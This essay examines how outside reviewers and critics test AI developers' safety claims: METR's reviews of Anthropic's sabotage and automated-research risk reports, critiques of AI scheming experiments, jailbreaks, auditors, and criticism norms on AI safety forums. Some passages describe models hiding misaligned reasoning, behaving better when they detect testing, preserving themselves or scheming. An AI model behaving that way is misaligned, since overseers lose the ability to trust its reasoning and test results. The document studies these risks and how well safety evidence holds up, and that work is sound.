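A model that succeeds 15 percent of the time on one attempt would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true gain is usually smaller. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then allowed several attempts and changed the score to about 0.72. It made this change before Stein-Perlman published his analysis, so the change was not a response to him.

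A decent reply to the main complaint is that tests rarely require a model to remember things for weeks or learn on the job, whereas real work does. A model might therefore beat experts on a biology quiz without being much use to someone trying to build a weapon. That could justify a very high threshold, but a company that relies on this argument ought to make it in the report. Stein-Perlman's examples of bad testing are weaker evidence. He admitted to picking them because they were bad, since the companies had not published enough for a systematic comparison.

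The work required, K, was small because Stein-Perlman needed only public documents and a good understanding of the tests. He wrote that some experts already knew about the problem but nobody had written it up. The priority rule may explain why, since an expert gets little credit for writing down what other experts already know. Stein-Perlman did not expect his criticism to achieve much, because he doubted that test results had much influence on the companies' decisions.

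### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR can check more of the argument because Anthropic shows it unpublished material. METR accepts donations, and Anthropic did not pay for METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the note on independence in METR (2026).

Its first full review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might impose later, and published it with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

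For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, saw the internal review and sent Anthropic written questions. They also got permission to interview employees privately to check whether the company's answers matched what its staff believed, but had interviewed only one by publication. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models.

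Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but this works less well if training has pushed the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic at first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

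An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. This helps anyone who relies on the report, but it leaves much of the reviewers' best work visible only in a footnote and an appendix. A critic who wanted credit would get more of it by waiting until after publication to point out the errors.

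METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but disagreed with some of the reasoning. It thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out two possibilities: that the model had misaligned thoughts it did not write down, and that the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested.

METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in March on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. They agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. They also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

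The reviewers added that they were more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a reviewer to use in March, but nobody has it when a developer decides whether to release a model.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's harshest review came in May 2026. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

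The most reassuring answer the 16 employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that this answer could mean anything from 0 to 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would have given the same answer as people who thought it was zero.

Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and afterwards wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only with those five could bias the result. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think the model meets the threshold, 12 think it does not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. Three people from each group will then give the worrying answer. If the company talks only to those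 six, it will correct the three who gave the worrying answer by mistake but miss the one who gave the reassuring answer by mistake. METR saw only summaries of the real conversations, but nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also learned that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question. METR proposed saying that fifteen participants had put the chance below 50 percent and that one had not directly answered. It published a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would make this correction.

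A further objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. AI could do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but progress might speed up enough to cause the same dangers.

In its summary, METR (2026) accepts that the risk was very low but calls Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR based its own judgment on its tests of the model and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This still counts as a refutation, because it shows that the published evidence did not support the claim. It may be the clearest refutation so far of a frontier developer's safety claim. METR could have done hardly any of this from public documents alone, although the Opus 4.6 system card did mention the five worrying answers.

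### What METR may publish

Anthropic has had some control over everything METR published about these reports. In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because the two had a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes. Anthropic could veto publication of the May 2026 review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic could also edit METR's short summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

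Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also worked under a veto. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

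A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their wording to avoid a veto. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful protection because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, which at least lets readers judge how far to trust its reviews. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had, and it calls for a standard format.

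In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

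METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, and on this subject it may also be a safety reason. But other researchers cannot check METR's conclusion any better than they could check Anthropic's, so they have to decide whether to trust METR.

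### A number just below two

METR used the same access to review what Anthropic said in August about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up its research. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the version METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".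 METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

An estimate that close to the line says little about which side the truth is on. If the uncertainty were a normal distribution around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be

P(Z > (2 − 1.97) / 0.3) = P(Z > 0.1) ≈ 46 percent

Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower this somewhat. The public statement may well have been true, but outsiders could not have known how uncertain the company was without seeing the private version.

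METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions while criticising its evidence. The simplest explanation is that the conclusions were right. But METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next review, and rejecting a conclusion would be more awkward than rejecting an argument, so METR might be holding back. The May review is some evidence against this, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which few companies would welcome.

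METR's staff gain influence and a reputation for fairness, but these reviews do not bring the conference papers and prizes that help an academic career. Anthropic is also at a disadvantage because it discloses its reasoning. METR has reviewed its risk reports five times in about thirteen months, and would have had much less to criticise if the company had kept its reasoning secret.

### Warnings need critics too

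Researchers can also win attention by claiming that models are dangerous. In 2025 Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised the evidence that models *scheme*, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

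The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim was learning to make sentences, but when he studied the videotapes he concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who studied language in apes attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were testing. They see signs of the same problems in research on AI scheming.

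Anecdotes are not enough to show that a model is trying to preserve itself, because it might behave the same way without a threat. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30 of 100 trials after reading that its developer plans to replace it, and in 28 of 100 trials when nobody mentions replacing it. The threat then explains almost none of the rule-breaking, and the researchers may have written a confusing rule.

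The paper is a critique in the wider sense. It faults weak experiments but does not show that models never scheme, and better experiments might still find that they do. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and claimed that it showed a method "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. A paper about weak experiments cannot support that accusation about motives. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that most scheming papers "skip basic scientific rigor". The Cambridge researcher José Orallo, who has worked on evaluating machine learning for years, thought the field of AI evaluation was in disarray because some people ignored the lessons of the past.

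These critics were hard to dismiss as defenders of the industry because they worked for a government rather than a developer, and their institute takes the risks of AI seriously. People who already disliked warnings about AI could also cite the paper in support of their view, which probably helped it spread, much as a simple message had helped Apple's puzzle paper.

### A blogger reads the Mythos 5.2 system card

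Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who quoted Nathan Calvin's account of the OpenAI subpoena, writes long commentaries on new system cards. He publishes them on Substack, where readers can subscribe, and does not depend on developers for access. By November 2026 he had written so many that he focused on what was new in each card. This saves time, but an error that a developer repeats from one card to the next is likely to go unnoticed.

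Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had asked teams of specialists to work on difficult problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

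Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If the time saved grew by the same proportion with each of the next two models, it would reach about 27 days and then about 48, and Anthropic could describe each step as a modest improvement on the last. Mowshowitz expects a sudden change at some point, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses these models share, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

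He agrees with the result but questions the test's validity, because he doubts that the result would have been different if the model had been dangerous. The criticism is hard for Anthropic to answer, because no one can confirm that the test detects a sudden change until one has happened.

Mowshowitz also rejected outright Anthropic's judgment that the model did not reach its threshold for automated research, calling it gaslighting. Anthropic had made that judgment a few days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9. He conceded that Anthropic's threshold decisions are usually good, although he thinks the borderline ones depend on "vibes".

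METR's reviewers had access that he lacked, but he could write whatever he liked within two days of the model's release. He also used METR's findings as evidence, so even a restricted review can help a critic who is under no restrictions.

### Jailbreaks and deeper critiques

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant to block. Public demonstrations of jailbreaks are common, but detailed critiques of threat models, thresholds and test validity are rare, and a small group of people wrote most of the critiques described here. Nobody seems to have published a count comparing the two, which would be difficult because many jailbreaks appear only as screenshots on social media.

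The formula pV − K − qL helps explain the imbalance. Someone can often find a jailbreak in an afternoon and prove it by showing the output, so K is low and p is high. A critic of a threshold may need weeks to understand it, and the developer can then reply that the critic has misjudged how much a score matters in practice. The rewards do not make up for this difference, because a striking jailbreak is easy to understand, while METR's complaint about the answers in a staff survey is unlikely to spread widely.

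The large supply of jailbreaks is a concern because they mostly don't test the same claims as other public challenges. Anthropic's safety case for Fable 5.2, for example, depends on two arguments. The first assumes that the model could help with known weapons and relies on safeguards to prevent this, so a jailbreak is good evidence against it. The second is that the model is not capable enough to help with novel weapons, with or without safeguards. Jailbreaks, however numerous, are evidence against this second argument only if they reveal an ability that the company missed.

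Critics are least likely to test the claims a developer relies on when it decides that a model does not need stronger protection. For example, Anthropic gave outsiders an early version of Mythos 5.1 to test for some risks, such as those from automated research, but disclosed no outside assessment of its evidence on chemical and biological weapons.

### Whether readers can recognise a good critique

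Critics can earn credit for careful work only if readers can tell it from careless work. *TASTE*, an August 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton, gives some idea of how hard this is. It used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experts' choice of the better proposal in each pair. The study estimated that a human would match the experts' choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model did so 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

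Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55, and a model that guessed would get at least that many right about one time in 26. If five models guessed, the best of them would do this well roughly one time in six, so the result is only weak evidence that any model had real judgment. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

The human figure is more encouraging, but experts still disagreed about nearly a quarter of the pairs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs in which the two proposals were about equally good. The proposals were also research plans, and finished critiques may be easier to judge because a reader can look up the passage a critique attacks.

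Suppose anyway that readers judge a critique correctly with probability a, and give credit V to every critique they think is good. A careful critic then expects aV and a careless one expects (1 − a)V, so the reward for being careful is

(2a − 1)V

If V is worth 20 weeks of work and a is 0.77, being careful earns a critic an extra 10.8 weeks' worth of credit. If a is 0.6, it earns only 4 weeks' worth. If doing the job properly takes 7 more weeks, it would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. If readers guessed, careful and careless critics would earn the same credit.

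AI models can already write a plausible critique of a system card in minutes, but they are much worse at judging whether the critique is good, if TASTE is a fair test. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report, and that review probably does not deserve much weight yet.

### Outside auditors

Reviewers may soon examine some safety claims whether or not they can earn a reputation from it. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies made in September.

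An auditor earns a fee even if every claim is true. It therefore has no reason to prefer famous claims or surprising results, and it can spend a week checking who answered a staff survey. In the formula, the fee replaces pV, so the size of the fee and the auditor's instructions determine which claims it checks. An auditor can also work before a model's release. METR's November review covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July, sixteen weeks earlier, and at the time of the review the company was four days from releasing Mythos 5.2.

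The obvious weakness is that the companies will choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract, so L does not disappear. METR avoided that conflict by doing its Mythos 5.1 evaluation unpaid, but it still depended on access. Letting someone other than the company's managers appoint the auditor would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do something similar, since it can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and he thought it should next time.

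The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure for testing a model without checking whether the test would have caught a dangerous one.

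## How criticism works on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

AI safety researchers often criticise each other on three online forums instead of in journals. LessWrong is for discussing reasoning and AI. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and only approved members can post there directly. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded a lot of AI safety research. Critics can post on these sites without first persuading a reviewer, and their targets often reply within days. Stein-Perlman, for example, used LessWrong to post his analysis of developers' test reports.

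### Karma and weighted votes

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a writer's *karma* is roughly the total of these votes. Karma brings status and makes a member's own votes count for more. On LessWrong, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new member and 2 from someone with 1,000 karma, according to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*. Members can also cast strong votes, whose weight varies much more. In an EA Forum debate, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one member complained that a strong vote is worth 2 points from a new user and 8 from a user with high karma.

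A few established members can therefore outvote a larger number of newcomers. If ten newcomers each give a critical comment 1 point and two established members each take away 8, the comment ends up worse off:

10 × 1 − 2 × 8 = −6

One member complained that reasonable comments in threads about animal welfare sank after a couple of heavy downvotes. A reader of *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* thought insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, though other members in the discussion reported strong votes worth 8.

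Weighted voting puts anyone who criticises a widely shared belief at a disadvantage from the start, because people earn the strongest votes by writing things that existing members like. There is still a reasonable case for it. A participant in the discussion of *Vote Strength* recalls that LessWrong weighted votes partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. On the EA Forum, another member credited weighted voting with keeping moderation sustainable, and usually agreed when other members voted a post below zero.

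Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so readers can reward a good argument they disagree with. Members do not always know what this vote means. For example, when someone explained that the crossed-out text in their earlier comment was sarcasm, others voted to disagree with the explanation.

LessWrong's moderators also *curate* a small number of posts, featuring them and emailing them to subscribers. Each winter, members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which ones have held up. By then, readers may know whether a prediction came true or anybody found the idea useful. But the review probably does little for obscure posts, because somebody has to remember a post to nominate it.

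### What members expect of critics

Members expect critics to attack claims, not people, and to say how confident they are. Members also admire *steelmanning*, which means answering the best version of an opponent's argument, even if the opponent put it badly. The EA Forum's moderators do not hide criticism just because they think it is bad.

A dispute from 2025 shows these customs working fairly well. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. One of their supporting models extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of it, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take

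T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling took a hypothetical five months, AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks after 50 months, regardless of the length of the tasks it can complete today.

In June, a blogger who writes as titotal criticised this curve and other parts of the model in a long forum post. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, said they would fix most of them, and offered a $500 reward, but they still defended their main conclusion. Because the model was a forecast, nobody could settle the larger disagreement by rerunning an experiment. The published model was still detailed enough for an outsider to find mistakes in it.

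### Whether to show the target a draft

Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, argued that people in effective altruism who criticise one of the movement's organisations should normally send it a draft first, about a week before publishing. Without a warning, its staff have to drop their other work and answer at once, or else reply later, when many readers have moved on. He gave the example of a post that questioned a $1.6 million grant from Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors. Kaufman thought it read like an exposé of corruption, and that many people would have drawn the wrong conclusion if Founders Pledge had not replied quickly. (Another reader thought it was just a dull account of somebody looking for information and not finding it.)

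Kaufman asked critics to give notice, not to get permission. He said they were free to publish the draft unchanged and to decline to argue about it privately. He also admitted that some people, himself included, can lose the motivation to finish a post if they have to wait, and he expected the norm to prevent "a few good posts".

Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, saw greater drawbacks than Kaufman did in expecting critics to contact an organisation first. Some critics fear retaliation and are also afraid to say so. He gave the hypothetical example of an employee at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before its collapse in 2022, who might well have kept quiet if expected to contact their managers first. Kaufman then added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. Pace said this helped a lot, although he thought contacting the target of a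 criticism could be stressful even for someone with no such history.

Pace also argued that people can trust an organisation only if they believe they would have heard any bad news about it, which is the point of the earlier calculation about silence. He guessed that a duty to make contact would have raised the chance of losing two critical accounts he valued, or of getting them a year late, by about 40 percent. If he meant percentage points, applying his guess to the earlier calculation cuts the chance that somebody exposes a real problem from 80 to 40 percent. A reader who hears nothing should then put the chance of a problem at about 38 percent instead of 17 percent. But Pace's guess concerned people with painful personal experiences, and the effect on someone criticising a research paper is probably much smaller.

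One commenter rejected the norm completely, arguing that a critic has duties to the public but owes the target no consideration. Another asked whether people who praise an organisation should have to send their drafts to its biggest critics. Kaufman liked the idea but did not know how a writer would find those critics, or whether they could all be trusted with a draft. If only critics have to wait a week, criticism takes longer to publish than praise.

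There is a little evidence on how much work the norm involves. Elizabeth, an EA Forum writer who had been wary of it, contacted 14 people and organisations about a draft that mentioned them. Ten replied by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours. Finding a missing email address took her less than two minutes on average. She warned that the replies were probably faster than usual because nobody had more than a few paragraphs to check. A longer or harsher post could take much more time. *Productive criticism*, an EA Forum guide to sharing drafts, reports several cases in which targets drew critics into long exchanges. It recommends a "soft norm" that critics can ignore if the matter is urgent or if they expect pressure or hostility.

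Forum members disagreed about Kaufman's proposal. At one point the same post had 171 points and 5 comments on the EA Forum, but 19 points and 69 comments on LessWrong, which shows how little we can learn from karma. There seems to be no systematic data on whether critical posts earn more or less karma than others, and anyone collecting it would have to allow for differences this large.

### Omega's critique of Redwood Research

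In the same week as Kaufman's post, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published the first of its *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, on Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Omega included one senior and one junior AI safety researcher, along with others who knew the San Francisco Bay Area community well. They wrote that they would have liked to use their names but thought it would be "professionally unwise". They sent Redwood a draft.

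Omega looked for organisations with large budgets that had received little scrutiny, whereas most critics prefer claims that are already famous. It considered organisations that received more than $10 million a year, and left out OpenAI and MIRI, an older AI safety institute, because other people had already criticised them.

It alleged that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, published too little and had produced an underwhelming amount of research for the money. It also described burnout, abrupt dismissals and trial periods of up to four months, but said it could not give some of the details without exposing its sources.

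Omega was also worried about Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which had given it $20 million. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Many of the funder's staff worked in Constellation, an office that Redwood ran. Research can't be publicly refuted until it is published, and Omega argued that Redwood had little need to publish its work to impress funders, since its main one could see it anyway.

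Some of Omega's own figures were open to question. It wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, without 3.5 times the output. That ratio seems to include all of the $21 million that Redwood had received over about two years, a third of which was for an office, Constellation. Without that third, Redwood had about $7 million a year and CHAI about $3 million, a ratio of 2.3. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, pointed out the mistake, and Omega agreed that people should use the lower total.

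Thomas thanked the critics and said he shared many of their concerns. He said Redwood's most important error was growing too quickly. He disagreed with the critics about which of Redwood's research mattered most, and denied that the team had started its failed adversarial training project without understanding earlier work. One reader was surprised that he had not responded to the section on conflicts of interest.

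The best technical argument in the comments was about Redwood's attempt to train a language model never to describe somebody getting injured, which had fallen well short. Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising", given how many defenses against adversarial examples had already failed. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that people can say this about any ambitious project once it has failed. Colleagues had told him that several of his own most successful projects would not work. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but taken too long to notice that its methods were not working. Omega agreed that the problem was worth choosing and changed the post to make this clear.

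Steinhardt also said in the discussion that he was disappointed that the funder, Open Philanthropy, had not supported some excellent academics. A grantmaker there replied that she had been too slow to follow up with people he had suggested, and that she planned to talk to several of them. A journal letter about Redwood's research would probably not have prompted that reply.

Thomas has since moved to running Constellation and chairs Redwood's board, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. No evidence links the move to Omega's post. The post earned little karma on LessWrong, perhaps because Omega posted it there several weeks late.

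### The critique of Conjecture

Omega's second target, in June 2023, was Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up that had raised about $10 million, mostly from investors. Omega called Conjecture's research low-quality and said the company had hired too quickly. Omega also accused the chief executive of describing the company differently to investors and to people in AI safety. The sources for that accusation wanted to remain confidential, so readers could not check it.

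Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and refused to answer it point by point. It alleged that most of the material came from private discussions with grantmakers. Omega replied that more than 90 percent came from public information and its own impressions, although it removed some details. Conjecture also suggested that it was being attacked because it had criticised people in effective altruism for supporting the large AI developers. Omega denied this, but readers who did not know who had written the draft had no good way to judge whether the denial was true.

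One reader objected that Omega was much too confident, especially in advising people not to work at Conjecture. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody demands much evidence from someone who recommends an employer, so it would be odd to demand more from someone who warns against one. The reader largely accepted this. Omega reworded its advice to say that most other AI safety organisations were better places to work, and described the kind of person who might still do well at Conjecture. Both sides changed their positions, which is rare in the disputes over Sabre or Google's chip-design paper.

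### What anonymity costs a critic

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to Omega on the EA Forum, accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing but called Omega's use of it an obvious route to abuse. It asked the group to disclose its funding, employers and conflicts of interest. Omega had already warned readers that it might be biased or have something to gain. That general warning did not help readers decide which claims to doubt, but a full list of employers might have identified the group's members.

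Anonymity also removes most of the reward. In the earlier example, a researcher who depends on a developer's models spends 7 weeks on a critique, and the risk of retaliation turns the expected return into a loss of 1.5 weeks. If the researcher publishes anonymously and is never identified, they avoid retaliation but get no credit, so the expected loss is the full 7 weeks. Someone who wanted only a better reputation would lose less by publishing under their own name, and would lose nothing by not writing the critique, so anonymous critics need some other motive.

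Anonymous critics can still get hurt. *Omega's Shortform* describes how one author spent many weekends on the Conjecture post and then several hours answering comments. The author took the negative reactions hard and suspected that people would have phrased them differently if the group's members had used their names. "It feels like people don't realize that we are people too", the author wrote. Several readers replied with encouragement, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He disagreed strongly with both critiques but wanted to see more like them and offered to help.

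### Whether the forums reward the right criticism

Habryka's offer and Redwood's response both support the view that these communities treat critics unusually well. In 2022 the EA Forum also held a contest for criticism of effective altruism, which drew 341 entries and awarded prizes to 31. The top prizes went to Alex Bates, who examined GiveWell's model for comparing charities, and Jennifer Lin, who reviewed an Open Philanthropy researcher's forecast of when AI might transform the world.

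Both winners criticised influential work by important organisations. But they were criticising published models, whose assumptions and numbers anyone could inspect, and neither had to accuse anybody of bad behaviour. The choice of winners is better evidence of what the judges valued than of what the other 339 entries were like. About a month after the results came out, FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and its charitable fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived. Outsiders could hardly have uncovered the fraud by reading public documents, and an essay contest was unlikely to attract the insiders who could.

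Other members think the movement accepts criticism of details much more easily than criticism of its leaders, funders or basic beliefs. The field is small, so a critic's target may be a friend, a future employer or an adviser to the person who decides on the critic's next grant. Critics with no such ties may also be getting harder to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do safety research that universities might once have done.

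These ties may move criticism into private conversations instead of silencing it completely. Omega had heard that some of Redwood's leaders believed papers from other alignment organisations, including Anthropic, made false claims. If so, people well qualified to refute those papers had shared their doubts with colleagues, while other readers went on trusting the results.

Omega finished its critiques of a nonprofit and a start-up. It had planned to write next about Constellation and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and then about Anthropic, a frontier developer, but those critiques don't seem to have appeared. The group said only that it was taking a short break, so its members may have been tired rather than afraid.
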